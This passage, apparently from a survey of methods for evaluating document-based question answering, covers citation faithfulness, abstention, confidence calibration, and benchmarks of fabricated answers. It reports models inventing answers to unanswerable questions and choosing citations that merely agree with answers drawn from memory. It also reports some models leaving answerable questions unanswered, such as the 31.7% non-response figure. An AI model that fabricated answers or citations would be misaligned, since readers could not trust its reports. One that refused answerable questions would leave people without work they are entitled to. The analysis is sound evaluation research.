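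Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models could not separate claims made from memory from other cited claims. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This makes sense for ordinary documents but doesn't fit their experiment, in which the passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its date in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the other cited claims did. A simple search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the entailment models seem to have missed plain contradictions.

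Among methods that don't edit the passages, the best one compared the probability the model assigned to the disputed word with and without the passages. It ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the effect of removing one passage at a time achieved only 54–67%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even the best method is too inaccurate to use for flagging claims, partly because it detects what information the model had learned, not what it used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead alters the model's internal activations to find which parts affect its citations. That requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

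A reader who opens the cited passage and finds the claim there may not care how the model produced it, so support and location matter most when checking a single answer. Faithfulness matters more when someone has to decide whether to trust the system on other documents. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching clause will do well on standard contracts but may miss an unusual notice period.

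### Citations for inferential answers

An inferential answer often needs several citations that support it only when combined, as passages C and D do for the total of 55 seats. ALCE allows for this by joining the cited passages before checking whether they support the answer.

CiteVQA includes many such questions, though its scoring can credit incomplete evidence. One question asks how much an energy gap in a material widens between two states. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 to get 0.26 electronvolts. The boxes it cited matched only half of the crucial elements, short of the required 60%. The response still received full credit because the judge gave the evidence 4 out of 5.

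Masking one element at a time can also miss necessary evidence. Suppose the answer is the total capacity of the reading room and the children's room. If two paragraphs both give the reading room's capacity, hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as crucial. The children's room's capacity is stated only once, so that statement does count as crucial. A model could then cite only that statement and still match all the evidence counted as crucial.

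DocAttriBench mostly avoids these difficulties by filtering out questions with several evidence boxes and trying to remove those whose evidence is spread across the page. This makes the marked locations more reliable, but it means the benchmark barely tests inference across passages.

Citation is harder when a model has to combine sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched 55.3% of the crucial elements when the evidence was in several documents and 68.9% when it was in a single document. Arithmetic does not seem to make citation harder, since the model's joint score on CiteVQA's 207 quantitative questions was 82.6, above its overall 76.0. Numbers in a table may be easier to locate than the basis for a general conclusion.

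Some steps in an answer have no source to cite. CiteVQA's prompt exempts pure reasoning and calculation from citation, while ALCE gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0. A model that wrote "40 plus 15 is 55" as a separate sentence would lose marks only under ALCE. Steps that use common knowledge, such as a calendar, raise the same problem, so the citation rule should match the test's rule about inference.

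### Citations when the answer is absent

When a model abstains because the Harrow Street document doesn't name the architect, the evidence for the abstention is the whole document. Passage A doesn't name the architect, but B, C or D might, so anyone verifying the abstention has to read or search all four passages.

Under ALCE's recall metric, a correct abstention without a citation scores no higher than a fabrication. Suppose the model in the worked example had written "The document does not name a designer" without a citation, instead of crediting Ana Ruiz. Precision would rise to 100%, because all four remaining citations contribute. But recall would stay at 75%, because an uncited sentence scores the same as an unsupported one.

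CiteVQA and DocAttriBench don't test abstention. Every question in CiteVQA has at least one crucial element, and a response without a box gets a precision of 0. DocAttriBench tries to filter out questions that the page doesn't answer. *RefusalBench* and the other abstention tests don't check citations. *Look as You Think* (2025) uses a collection that partly addresses this gap by replacing the page that contains the answer with an irrelevant one, so the model has no correct box to give.

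Leaving abstentions out of the citation scores can distort comparisons between models. Khan and Bhuyan allowed their models to reply "I don't know", which they did for 15–52% of questions. Their citation results therefore cover a different selection of questions for each model. A model that abstains on difficult questions may look better at citing just because it answers the easy ones, so the abstention rate should appear next to the citation scores.

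A model that abstains can still cite the closest information in the document. If asked what time the library opened on 4 May, it could reply that the document gives the date, citing A, but not the time. A grader can check the statement about the date against A and the statement about the time against the whole document. The citation helps the reader see what is missing, but it does not prove that the time appears nowhere in the document.

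Sometimes a passage proves a negative. If the Harrow Street document stated that the building contains only the two reading areas and an entrance hall, that sentence would entail that there is no café. "Does it have a café?" would then be an inferential question with the answer "no", and the model should cite that sentence.

A model that abstains could list the pages it searched. In a system that opens pages one at a time, a log can confirm that list. When the whole document is in the context window, a log shows only that the text was available, so it can't support a claim that the model checked every page. A more useful check is to have a person or another model look for a passage that answers the question. Finding one shows that the abstention was wrong, but finding none is weaker evidence that it was right, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

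## Measuring expressed uncertainty and calibration

A model can state how confident it is in an answer instead of answering flatly or abstaining. If asked which weekday the Harrow Street library opened on, it could reply, "Tuesday, but I'm only about 70% sure." A reader who has time to check only some answers could then start with the doubtful ones, provided the stated confidence reflects how likely each answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

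One confidence figure can cover two different doubts: whether the document contains an answer, and which answer is right. Suppose a scan of the Harrow Street document has a smudge on the opening date, which could be 4 May or 14 May. The document clearly gives a date, but a reader can't be sure which. With "Is the library open on Sundays?", only one answer is likely, and the doubt is whether the document supports it. If any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, the two doubts combine like this:

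P(answer is right) = P(document answers the question) × P(answer is right, given that it does)

A model could be 60% confident in an answer for two different reasons. It could be certain that the document contains a date but only 60% sure how to read it because it is smudged, in which case the reader needs to see both possible dates. Or, when asked about Sunday opening, it could be sure of its answer if the document contains one, but only 60% sure that it does. The reader then needs to know that the document mentions only the Monday closing. When a model abstains, its confidence concerns only whether the document contains an answer, so a test should score confidence in answers and in abstentions separately.

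### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure expressed uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very confident". This works with any model, but the model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the answer, so that confidence need not match how often the model is right.

**Token probabilities.** A model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and 40 give 0.13, so a long answer looks doubtful even if every word in it was likely. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but many near-certain words can then hide one doubtful name. Both versions also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, because a model may split its probability between "4 May 2021" and "May 4,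 2021". Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods that Agnimo and colleagues compared, is meant to separate the two. It takes the ten most likely tokens at each position and uses an entailment model to sort them into those that agree with the top choice, those that contradict it, and the rest. It then measures how much probability falls on each of the first two groups and ignores the third.

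A tester can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one date count as agreement. In a simplified version that counts each answer equally, seven replies of "Tuesday" and three of "Wednesday" give an entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61, while ten matching replies give 0. The method should catch facts that a model makes up differently each time, such as the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

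**Self-assessment.** The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct and uses the probability that the model assigns to "true".

**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A small program can search them for patterns that accompany wrong answers or missing information. Users of closed models often get only text, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence and on repeated answers to the same question.

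### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence.

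| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The calibration error is 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from the answers with the highest stated confidence. Such overconfidence lowers the score under the rule that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a model that relied on its stated confidence would answer all 60 questions it had marked at 95% and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

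ECE is reliable only when each bin contains many answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives only ten answers at 70% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, purely by chance. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 64% of the time overall, so it could reduce its ECE to 0 by stating 64% confidence for every answer.

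The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes dominate the score. The table shows how the score changes when the model gives the same 100 answers but states its confidence differently.

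| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.17 | 0.264 |
| 64% for every answer | 0 | 0.230 |
| 70% for 60 answers, 55% for 40 | 0 | 0.225 |

Stating 50% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the original figures are worse than no information. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also distinguishes the last two rows, but only slightly, because accuracies of 70% and 55% are close.

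### Ranking answers by confidence

Often a user only needs to know which answers to trust more than others. A risk-coverage curve shows how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and keeps a growing share of them, starting from the top. Coverage is the share kept, and risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong. In the example, keeping the 60 most confident answers gives a risk of 30%, and keeping all 100 gives 36%. The risk would stay around 36% throughout if the confidence figures were useless, but would start near zero and climb only towards the end if they were good.

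AUROC is a common summary of the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example scores only 0.58.

Both measures depend only on the order of the answers, so a model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model states 99% for answers that are right 90% of the time and 98% for answers that are right 40% of the time. A cutoff between 98% and 99% separates the two groups, although the model is overconfident in both. A developer with labelled answers could measure these accuracies and replace 99% with 90% and 98% with 40%, but would have to check that the new figures also held for other documents. This correction would not help a model that states 64% for every answer, because its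 figures don't distinguish between answers.

Unanswerable questions raise the whole risk-coverage curve. If a third of the questions have no answer, a model that answers every question will have a risk of at least 33% at full coverage, even if it gets all the answerable ones right. Risk-coverage curves from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests contain a similar share of unanswerable questions.

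### Turning hedging words into numbers

In ordinary use, models express doubt with words such as "probably" or "it appears that". To calculate a calibration error, a tester has to turn these words into probabilities. One way is to fix their meaning in the prompt. Muhamed and colleagues did this for *RefusalBench*, their test of questions and passages with deliberate defects:

| Level | Range given in the prompt |
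|---|---|
| Very confident | 90–100% |
| Confident | 70–90% |
| Somewhat confident | 50–70% |
| Uncertain | 30–50% |
| Very uncertain | Below 30% |

They then used the midpoint of each range, so "very confident" counts as 95%.

If the model chooses its own words to express uncertainty, the tester could ask a group of readers what probability each phrase suggests and take the average. Readers will disagree about some phrases, but this measures what an answer conveys to them. Alternatively, the tester could count how often answers containing "probably" are right. If 80% are, a developer can read "probably" as 80% in that model's future answers. The tester can't use that figure to test calibration on the same answers, because every phrase would look perfectly calibrated.

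The grader also needs to see what the hedge applies to. "The document mentions only a Monday closing, so the library is probably open on Sundays" presents a guess and gives the basis for it. "It was probably designed by Ana Ruiz" is still a fabrication because it has no such basis.

A model could also add "this may not be accurate" to every answer. Some graders would reward that, for example by treating any answer with a caveat as an abstention or by halving the penalty for a hedged mistake. But blanket hedging doesn't help a reader decide what to check, so it should earn no credit. The Brier score alone does not ensure this. In the table above, stating 64% for everything beats the overconfident original. A tester can correct for this by measuring the improvement over the best constant figure:

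skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score for stating the average accuracy every time)

By this measure, blanket hedging scores 0 at best. The original model scores −0.14, and the version that states 70% and 55% scores 0.02.

### Stated confidence in RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues asked models to give one of five confidence levels with every answer or refusal, but only on the single-passage questions. All the models were badly calibrated.

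| | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.226 | 0.519 |
| Answers | 0.406 | 0.580 |
| Overall | 0.286 (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 0.546 (GPT-4.1) |

Each model expressed the highest confidence level in 73–99% of its responses. At that level, Claude was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 40.6%. For the model at 99%, confidence would not help users decide which answers to check, because nearly all of them would have the same label.

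When nearly all responses fall in one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is roughly the gap between 95% and the model's accuracy. For GPT-4.1, that gap is 54.4 points, almost exactly its overall ECE. The differences in ECE between models therefore mostly reflect their accuracy on this test and are weak evidence of how well each model assessed its own answers.

The scoring also makes confidence in refusals look worse calibrated than it was, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as wrong even if the model was right to refuse. Measuring confidence in the decision to refuse separately from confidence in the reason would show how much of the error comes from this rule.

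Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models are better calibrated on refusals than on answers. The prompt may have contributed slightly to this difference, because its example answer had the highest confidence level and its example refusal had the second highest. A model that copied these levels would be scored as 95% confident in its answers and 80% confident in its refusals, which would reduce the measured overconfidence of its refusals. But models chose the highest level for at least 73% of responses, so copying could explain only a few points of the difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use the scale differently.

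### Uncertainty estimators on RAGTruth

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether other signs of uncertainty reveal hallucinations. For their document-based task, they used hand-marked responses from *RAGTruth*, with 1,959 from each of three small models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). Of these responses, 57–67% contained a hallucination. They fed each response back through the model that had written it to recover the token probabilities.

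The table gives results for some of the 46 methods, averaged over the three models. The rows for response length and AlignScore, a small model that checks the response against the document, are there for comparison. The last column is 1 if discarding the most uncertain responses first works as well as discarding the hallucinated ones first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding responses at random.

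| Method | AUROC | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| AttentionScore (from the model's attention weights) | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Self-assessment | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Average token probability | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | −0.05 |

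Counting tokens detected hallucinations as well as the best uncertainty estimator did, since longer responses have more room for errors. For the larger Llama model, the hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, counting tokens was barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.54–0.57. Length may also partly indicate which of RAGTruth's three tasks a response belongs to.

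Among responses of similar length, some estimators still worked, but not for every model. For Mistral, the probability of the whole response and claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in every length group. For both Llama models, the same two estimators were close to chance or below it. Self-assessment was somewhat informative for the larger Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.63, and uninformative for the other two models. A developer therefore can't rely on results from another model to choose an estimator.

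An AUROC below 0.5 means an estimator tended to assign higher certainty to hallucinated responses than to supported ones. Semantic entropy may have done badly because it compares ten new responses with each other and does not use the one that people annotated. The responses averaged 194 tokens, and two texts of that length rarely have exactly the same meaning, so grouping them by meaning is less useful than grouping dates or names.

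The most extreme result was for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response is in the model's internal representation. Its AUROC was 0.27, so the hallucinated responses generally looked more typical than the supported ones. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.73, higher than any in the table, but a developer would need labelled examples to know whether to reverse them.

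These results don't rule out using uncertainty to find fabrications in short answers, where length matters less and repeated answers are easier to compare. The three models are also several years old. A more basic problem is that an estimator based only on the model's confidence will miss any invented detail that the model generated with high probability. A plausible detail, such as an opening time that suits most libraries, would have a high probability.

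### Signs of a missing answer inside the model

Estimators of this kind don't specifically measure whether the document contains an answer. Lavi and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B that indicates this more directly. For each of four datasets (SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue), they sampled 4,000 questions with passages, half of them unanswerable.

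Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it starts to reply, at each layer and at several token positions.
2. At each of these places, subtract the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The result is a direction, meaning a list of numbers that points from "answerable" towards "unanswerable".
3. Add each direction to the model's activations in turn, and keep the one that most increases the probability that the reply begins with the word "unanswerable".
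4. For a new question, measure how far the activations point in that direction, and classify the question as unanswerable if the result is above a cutoff.

The F1 scores ranged from 75.9 to 96.4 out of 100 when the direction came from the same dataset as the test questions, with averages of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A conventional classifier trained on the activations did slightly better, scoring 86.5 for Llama and 87.8 for Gemma. Both methods outperformed telling the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, so the activations contained information about missing answers that the models' replies did not fully reflect.

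The direction was more useful than the classifier on unfamiliar datasets. Moving to a dataset not used in training reduced the share of unanswerable questions caught by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. This makes it less likely that the direction only picked up a quirk of one dataset, such as mismatched wording after a passage was swapped. The best cutoff varied between datasets, so a developer would need some labelled questions from their own documents to set it.

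When the researchers added the direction to the activations at high strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction therefore influences whether a model abstains, as expected, since the researchers chose it for that effect. The experiment doesn't show that the models represent the absence of an answer separately from the decision to reply that a question is unanswerable. A developer also can't reduce fabrication simply by adding the direction for every question, because the models would abstain on answerable questions too.

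The equal split of questions makes the detector look more useful than it would be on many real collections. Its average scores correspond roughly to catching 84% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flagging 16% of answerable ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, about the same share as in QASPER. The detector would correctly flag 84 questions and wrongly flag 144, so 63% of its warnings would be false. It also detects only whether the document contains an answer, so it should not flag a question when the document gives the opening date but the model misreads it.

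### Reasoning models and impossible mathematics problems

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for similar signs in five small reasoning models. They used only mathematics problems, with no supplied document. Many of the unanswerable problems were altered competition problems, for example with a necessary fact deleted. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

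On a test with 284 unanswerable problems, the models abstained between 16.9% and 54.2% of the time. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which abstained least, gave a made-up answer to 27.8% of the problems and reached its 10,000-token limit without a conclusion on 55.3%.

To test whether the models had detected that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it replied "I don't know" at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model had many chances to give that reply. A model that replied "I don't know" at random 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 interruptions. Because the replies could be random, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave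 the correct reason, but they could already infer from the question that the problem was unanswerable.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the activations, which avoids leading questions. The classifiers became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end. But by then a model may have written that a value is missing, as s1.1 did with the ladder problem, and the classifier may only be detecting the effect of those words. Accuracy early in the reasoning is better evidence that the activations contain information about the missing value before the model mentions it.

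Liu and colleagues then used the classifiers to decide when to intervene. Whenever a classifier indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, a program inserted a strict instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. The program could also end the reasoning early. The table shows results for three of the models before and after this change.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
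|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply while accuracy fell by only one to three points, so the signal is useful in practice, at least on problems like those used to train the classifiers. Triggering the instruction whenever the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer worked less well. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised abstention from 21.1% to 41.6%, while using the classifier raised it to 73.9%.

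The experiments support the claim that a classifier can often tell from a model's activations that information is missing, even when the final answer gives no sign of it. The paper's title suggests something stronger, that the models knew the problems were unanswerable and answered anyway. But the classifier learned from labels that the model never had, and the model may have no reliable way to use the same information itself. It is also unclear whether the method would work for a long contract with no notice period. A mathematics problem usually becomes unsolvable as soon as one necessary value is missing, whereas a contract can contain several other periods that look like the answer.

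## Comparing models across document lengths and settings

Someone choosing a model to answer questions about a large set of records needs to know whether its fabrication rate rises with the amount of text. One of the largest studies of this uses the RIKER test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced the test, and Roig ran a bigger version in 2026 on 35 open-weight models.

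### Documents generated from a database

RIKER starts with a database of invented people, properties and companies. A program inserts these facts into templates to produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. An agent who closes a lease can also appear in field reports and an evaluation, as in a real company's files. No language model writes any of the text. The database also serves as the answer key, so marking needs no judge.

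The questions have twelve levels:

| Level | What the question asks for |
|---|---|
| L01 | A stated fact, such as the monthly rent |
| L02 | A simple inference, such as the length of a lease from its start and end dates |
| L03 | A fact from an optional section, such as a pet deposit |
| L04 | A fact that depends on several conditions in one document |
| L05 | A count, such as how many leases a landlord has |
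| L06 | A total or average across documents |
| L07 | A comparison, such as which of two landlords has more leases |
| L08 | A list, such as all of a landlord's tenants |
| L09 | An answer that takes several steps, such as the end date of a landlord's latest lease |
| L10 | A fact about a period, such as how many leases were active in one quarter |
| L11 | Something about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents |
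| L12 | A detail missing from one document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause |

Roig calls accuracy on L01–L04 "grounding" and accuracy on L05–L10 "aggregation". The fabrication rate is the error rate on the probes, L11 and L12. The names in L11 are unused names from the list that supplied the real ones, so they look just as plausible.

Combining L11 and L12 hides a useful distinction. A model can pass an L11 probe by searching for a name and not finding it, but to pass an L12 probe, it must find the right lease and detect that a clause is missing. Some L03 questions also have "N/A" as their correct answer, so a few unanswerable questions may count towards grounding.

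In the 2026 study, each model answered the questions eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The study tested all 35 models with about 32,000 tokens of documents (32K), 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K. The others were not built for the longer inputs. The paper does not give the number of probes, but its percentages are consistent with 126 at 32K, 180 at 128K and 233 at 200K.

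### Finding facts and inventing them

The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models achieved at any temperature.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
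| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | Not tested |

At 32K tokens, only seven of the 35 models fabricated answers to fewer than 10% of the probes, and the median model did so for about a quarter. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

A model's skill at finding facts did not predict how often it invented them. At the settings that gave their best overall scores, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air found similar shares of the facts in the documents (89.95% and 91.07%), but Llama fabricated answers to 53.04% of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 5.75%. A test without such questions would have rated the two models about equal.

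Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size and suggests that training explains the difference, but this explanation is a guess because the study does not compare training methods. The Llama 3.1 results partly support the point about size, since the 70B version fabricated more often than the 8B version (39.98%). But the 405B version did clearly better than both, and fabrication rates within the GLM family ranged from 1.19% to 16.27%, with the newest model doing worst. Someone choosing a model should therefore test the exact version they plan to use.

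### Longer inputs

The lowest rate rose from 1.19% at 32K to 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K, but these figures come from different groups of models. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, was not tested at 200K. Neither were four of the other six models that stayed below 10% at 32K.

Comparing the same models across lengths gives a different result. For the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, the median of the lowest rates rose only from 26.5% to 30.1%, and seven models improved. For the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median changed little between 32K (23.3%) and 128K (22.1%) but rose to 41.0% at 200K.

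GLM 4.6 changed the most. It was among the seven best models at 32K but fabricated answers to more than two-thirds of the probes at 200K. This was probably not specific to one set of documents, because the model also fabricated 78.6% of the time at 200K in the 2025 study. It also got worse at finding facts, with grounding of at most 57.94% at 200K. Qwen3 Next had the same fabrication rate at 32K but rose only to 10.25% at 200K, so a test at 32K would not have shown which of the two was safer to use at 200K.

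Roig correctly reports that no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200K, but Qwen3 Next came close. Assuming 233 probes with eight runs each, it fabricated 191 answers, and five fewer would have put it below 10%.

As inputs grew longer, scores fell more on questions that combine documents (aggregation) than on questions about a single one (grounding). Qwen3 Coder 480B's grounding score fell from 92.86% at 32K tokens to 81.71% at 200K, while its aggregation score fell from 93.07% to 60.70%. A count of leases is wrong if the model misses even one, and longer inputs contain more leases.

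The results do not isolate the effect of length. In the 2025 study, the 32K input contained 110 documents and the 200K input contained 637, most of them a few hundred tokens long. A model at 200K therefore had many more people and properties to confuse, which would not necessarily be true of one long contract. The questions also differed at each length. To isolate length, a tester could keep the questions and relevant documents the same and add irrelevant text around them. The Balzac experiment came closer to this by placing a paragraph of invented facts in texts of ten lengths.

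### Temperature

At temperature 1, a model picks each token according to the probabilities it has assigned. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.4 changes them to about 97% and 3%. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token.

Many developers set the temperature to 0 for factual work. This makes answers more consistent, but it can reduce fabrication on some questions and increase it on others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of abstaining on a probe and a 40% chance of inventing an answer. At temperature 0, it should abstain every time. If the chances are reversed, it should invent an answer every time.

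The measured effects of temperature were mixed and mostly small. Roig compared temperatures for 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. Roig concludes from the fabrication result that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

That conclusion does not follow, because the comparison sets temperature 0 against the best of three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, 0 would come first about a quarter of the time. It came first in 47% of cases, so it did better than a typical higher setting. The evidence is weaker than 90 comparisons would suggest, because some models appear several times on different hardware.

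Temperature also matters much less than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 70B's fabrication rate was 53.04% at the temperature where it was most accurate and 49.50% at the temperature where it fabricated least. For GLM 4.5, the corresponding rates were 1.88% and 1.19%.

A better reason to avoid temperature 0 with long inputs is that a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself until it reaches its output limit. At 128K, this happened in 14.05% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at temperature 0 and 2.05% at temperature 1. GLM 4.7's rate at 200K fell from 2.59% at temperature 0 to 0.05% at temperature 1.

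Avoiding these loops can lower accuracy, though. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200K in the 2025 study, the number of looping responses fell from 184 to 4, out of about 4,200, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. A developer would need to check both loops and accuracy at the length they plan to use.

### The same models on three sets of probes

The two RIKER studies tested some models three separate times at 32K. The main test in the 2025 study had about 11 probes, and a follow-up had 600, in four sets of 150. The paper's text describes the follow-up as a 128K test, but its list of experiments gives 32K, which fits the number of tokens used. Both the main test and the follow-up ran at temperature 0.4, while the 2026 column shows each model's lowest rate at any temperature.

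| Model | 2025, about 11 probes | 2025, 600 probes | 2026, about 126 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.19% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.04% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.35% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.04% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 19.84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.50% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate every time, and Llama 3.1 70B did badly every time. The order of the other models varied much more. DeepSeek V3.1 had a slightly higher rate than Qwen3 235B on the 600 probes, but less than a third of Qwen's rate in 2026.

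With only 11 probes, one question could change a model's rate by nine points, and Roig attributes Qwen3 Next's 40.9% to the small number of questions. But the model's fall from 19.9% on the 600 probes to 7.04% in 2026 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The documents or the mix of missing people and missing details may have differed.

In 2026, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time on Nvidia servers and 14.38% on AMD servers, both at temperature 0. Software may explain the difference, as Roig suspects that the two groups of servers had different versions of vLLM, the program that ran the models. For the other models compared in this way, the gap was at most 2.58 percentage points. Most of those gaps could be ordinary variation, since Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.01% and 21.63% on two sets of servers with the same Nvidia chips.

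RIKER does not depend on a judge to mark answers, and models cannot have learned the answers in training if the documents are new. But the evidence comes from one author, Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI and notes that nobody has replicated the results with another method. The documents are all in English and follow templates, whereas real company files contain scanning errors, odd layouts and contradictions, any of which could change how often a model invents an answer. The study also leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

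Reporting each model at its best setting makes the rates look slightly too low. A user who has not tested several temperatures will not know which is best, and the lowest of several noisy measurements is partly low by luck. A fairer method would choose the temperature using half the probes and report the rate on the other half.

### Tests that include closed models

Lech Mazur runs a leaderboard that measures what he calls confabulation, using recent articles and 201 misleading questions that a person has confirmed the articles do not answer. It also includes 2,612 questions that the articles do answer and counts how often a model fails to respond to them, in order to catch models that abstain on everything. The final score is the average of the confabulation and non-response rates, and lower is better.

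| Model | Fabrication | Non-response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (May 2025) | 5.9% | 15.3% | 10.62 |
| o3, high reasoning | 24.8% | 4.0% | 14.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 2.5% | 31.7% | 17.08 |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini is so small that two more fabricated answers would have reversed it. The separate rates of fabrication and non-response are more informative than the average. Claude fabricated about a tenth as often as o3 but left nearly a third of the answerable questions unanswered. Someone who can't check the answers might therefore prefer Claude, though o3 might be the better choice if most of the questions are answerable.

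Mazur warns that these are not typical hallucination rates, since the test keeps only unanswerable questions on which at least one model fabricated an answer. This selection may also favour newer models, because the test could include questions on which only an old model fabricated an answer, but not those on which only a model released later would do so. The results are also out of date, as MeshKore's *confabulations* (2026), a directory entry for the project, lists its last activity as 7 August 2025.

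Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, published by the commercial research site AIMultiple, provides more recent figures. The test has 204 questions about a metric missing from the target document, and it places material at the beginning, middle and end of a long context. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM 5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its result is labelled "agentic", so it may have worked through the text differently from the others.

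These scores suggest that some current models rarely invent a missing figure, even in a long text. They do not measure how often the same models refuse to give a figure that is present.

### Vectara's summaries

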